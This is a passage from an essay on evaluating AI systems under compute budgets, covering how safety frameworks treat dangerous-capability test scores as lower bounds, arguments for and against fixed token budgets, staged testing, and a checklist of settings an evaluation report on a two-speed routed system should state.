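The chapter covers models, not the systems built from them, so these tests don't apply to a router itself. But one of its recitals, the opening statements of principle, says a risk assessment should consider the system architecture and the computing resources available at inference, where the developer can reasonably foresee them. A developer that plans to put a model behind a router with an unlimited "think harder" button would have reason to test the model at that setting.

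OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is more specific about settings. To approximate everything an adversary could extract from a model, OpenAI tests a version that rarely refuses, using the highest-capability settings and the best scaffolding available at the time. It regards any one-time result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in use, and reassesses its tests as methods improve. The framework was still in force in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) applied the framework's highest cybersecurity threshold to Astra, the model then in development.

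In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. It also treats test scores as lower bounds, and it adds safety margins. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule out that the model had. This is consistent with reading scores as lower bounds, because a poor test then leads to more caution.

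The document also states that some evaluations can help show that a model has not reached a threshold. That is hard to reconcile with treating scores as lower bounds, unless the test is much easier than the dangerous task. A model that fails simple preliminary steps with plenty of budget is unlikely to manage the whole attack, but failing the attack itself under a tight cap is only weak evidence that the model can't do it. OpenAI's rules on measuring capabilities set no minimum number of tokens and don't require that the score has stopped rising as the budget grows.

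Anthropic took a similar approach in the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which asked testers to allow for the scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting a realistic attacker could use. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' practices with the EU's wording. An entry that appears to describe Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 lists flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and results over five attempts in some tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Flexible limits reduce the risk of stopping a run just before it succeeds, but other developers can't reproduce the score unless they know how far the testers extended the limits.

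### The case for fixed budgets

The main argument for fixed budgets is that without them, a system can score higher just by spending more. If a model has a 40 per cent chance of passing each programming task on a single try, letting it check its answers against the tests and try up to three times raises its success rate to 1 − 0.6³, or 78 per cent. A team that built those retries into complicated software could attribute the increase to a better design. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues made this argument in 2024, when they found that simple methods such as retrying could match elaborate AI agents on a programming benchmark at much lower cost.

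Later evaluators account for cost in different ways. RouterArena's ranking combines accuracy with price, Wang and colleagues compared routers with random mixtures of equal cost, and Epoch AI limits each attempt at its Erdős problems to $300. These rules make it harder to rank highly just by spending more, and they suit customers who pay for the answers.

When a two-speed system is compared with another model, the result can depend on whether the budget limits each query or the average across queries. Suppose a mid-sized model uses 4 units on every query and gets 84 per cent right. With a cap of 5 units per query, it beats the example system, which scores 80.0 per cent at best. With an average budget of 4 units, the example system scores higher, at 87.6 per cent, and uses an average of only 3 units. Both comparisons are fair in the sense that the two systems face the same limit, so which one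 is relevant depends on whether the customer has a deadline for each query or a monthly bill.

McFadyen and colleagues also want evaluators to compare generations of models at equal budgets, but across a wide range of budgets instead of at one low point. This answers the objection about unequal spending, because a reader can compare two systems at any budget on the curve. It also keeps the low-budget results, which help readers judge what people with few resources could do. A dangerous ability that costs $5 to use is a different problem from one that costs $50,000, and a single score at a very large budget would not distinguish them.

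The objection that thorough testing is unaffordable is harder to answer. If every run in McFadyen and colleagues' main experiment had used its whole budget, the runs would have used about 329 billion tokens in total. At an illustrative $1 per million tokens, that would cost $329,000, excluding the cost of staff to set up the tests or check the results. A university group or a small regulator could not afford this for every new model.

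Actual bills are usually lower than the cap allows, because most short answers end well before reaching it. The savings are smaller on long agent tasks, because a stuck model may continue to the limit, as about a third of the TerminalBench runs without feedback did.

Testing in stages can further reduce the number of tokens an evaluation uses. An evaluator might give 100 tasks a budget of 1 million tokens each and find that the model solves 60, stops without a solution on 25 and runs out of tokens on 15. Continuing only those 15 runs to 10 million tokens would add at most 135 million tokens, compared with 900 million if all 100 runs continued. This approach assumes that the model can't solve the 25 tasks where it stopped, even with more tokens, so the evaluator should also restart a few of them with a prompt to try a new approach.

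Forced escalation can be run on a sample of the queries. In the example, the escalated path has already answered 200 queries, and running it on the other 800 would use 8,000 units. Running it on a random 200 of those 800 would use 2,000 units and add about 1.2 points of standard error to the estimate for full escalation.

Safety rules already allow testing in stages. Under the EU code, developers can run lighter tests at chosen points in a model's life and follow them with a full assessment. OpenAI starts with automated tests that have preset warning levels, and can order a "deep dive" involving experts or outside evaluators. But a model that scores low in the first stage because of a tight budget may never reach the second, so the warning level needs a margin. A typical budget can probably lower some models' scores by 20 points or more. If a score of 50 per cent on similar tasks would indicate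 danger, a low-budget test should therefore trigger further work from 30 per cent upwards.

These arguments justify a fixed budget when the budget is part of the question, as it is for a customer choosing a product or a researcher comparing two designs. They don't justify using a capped score to conclude that a system lacks a dangerous ability. An evaluator who can't test every task with a generous limit would do better to test a random sample of tasks that way than to test all of them with a tight limit. The evaluator can calculate the error that comes from sampling, but can't know the size of the error from a tight limit until someone raises the limit.

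### What a report should state

Many published evaluations omit even basic settings. Gringras and Salahshoor found 18,574 papers from 2022 to early 2026 that evaluated language models. Among the papers on reasoning models that they checked in full, only 21 per cent reported whether reasoning was on or off. Only 18 per cent of all the papers they checked in full gave the test date. They propose a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, to supplement existing reporting standards in medicine and to serve as a stand-alone guide elsewhere.

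For any test that generates text, Verma recommends reporting the limit, the range of lengths used, the share of outputs that reached the limit, and the conditions that stop a response. A report on a two-speed system should include this information for each path, along with several items that a single model's report doesn't need. The right-hand column shows how an evaluator might fill in a report on the example system, tested without a cap.

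| Item | Entry for the example system |
|---|---|
| Version | Names of both models, reasoning settings, escalation threshold and date of the test |
| Scores | Default path alone 80.0%, system 87.6%, every query escalated 91.6% |
| Escalation | 20% under the system's own rule; users can request it for any query |
| Budget | No cap; otherwise its size and unit, whether it applies per query or on average, and any limits on single calls or time |
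| Computation used | Average 3 units, median 1, highest 11 |
| Unfinished responses | Share for each path, and how the grader treated them |
| Growth | Score with escalation forced, at the largest budget and at half of it |
| Attempts | Number of runs and submissions, how the score combines them, and any feedback on correctness |
| Tools | Software, internet access and instructions available to the model |
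| Refusals | Share of queries refused, and any fallback model that answered them |
| Grading | Rule for finding the answer, and error rate on a sample checked by hand |
| Questions | Number, source, mix of easy and hard, and whether they were public before the models' training ended |

A headline can include only a few of these. For the example system, it could be "87.6 per cent at an average of 3 units, with 20 per cent of queries escalated; 91.6 per cent at 10 units, with every query escalated."
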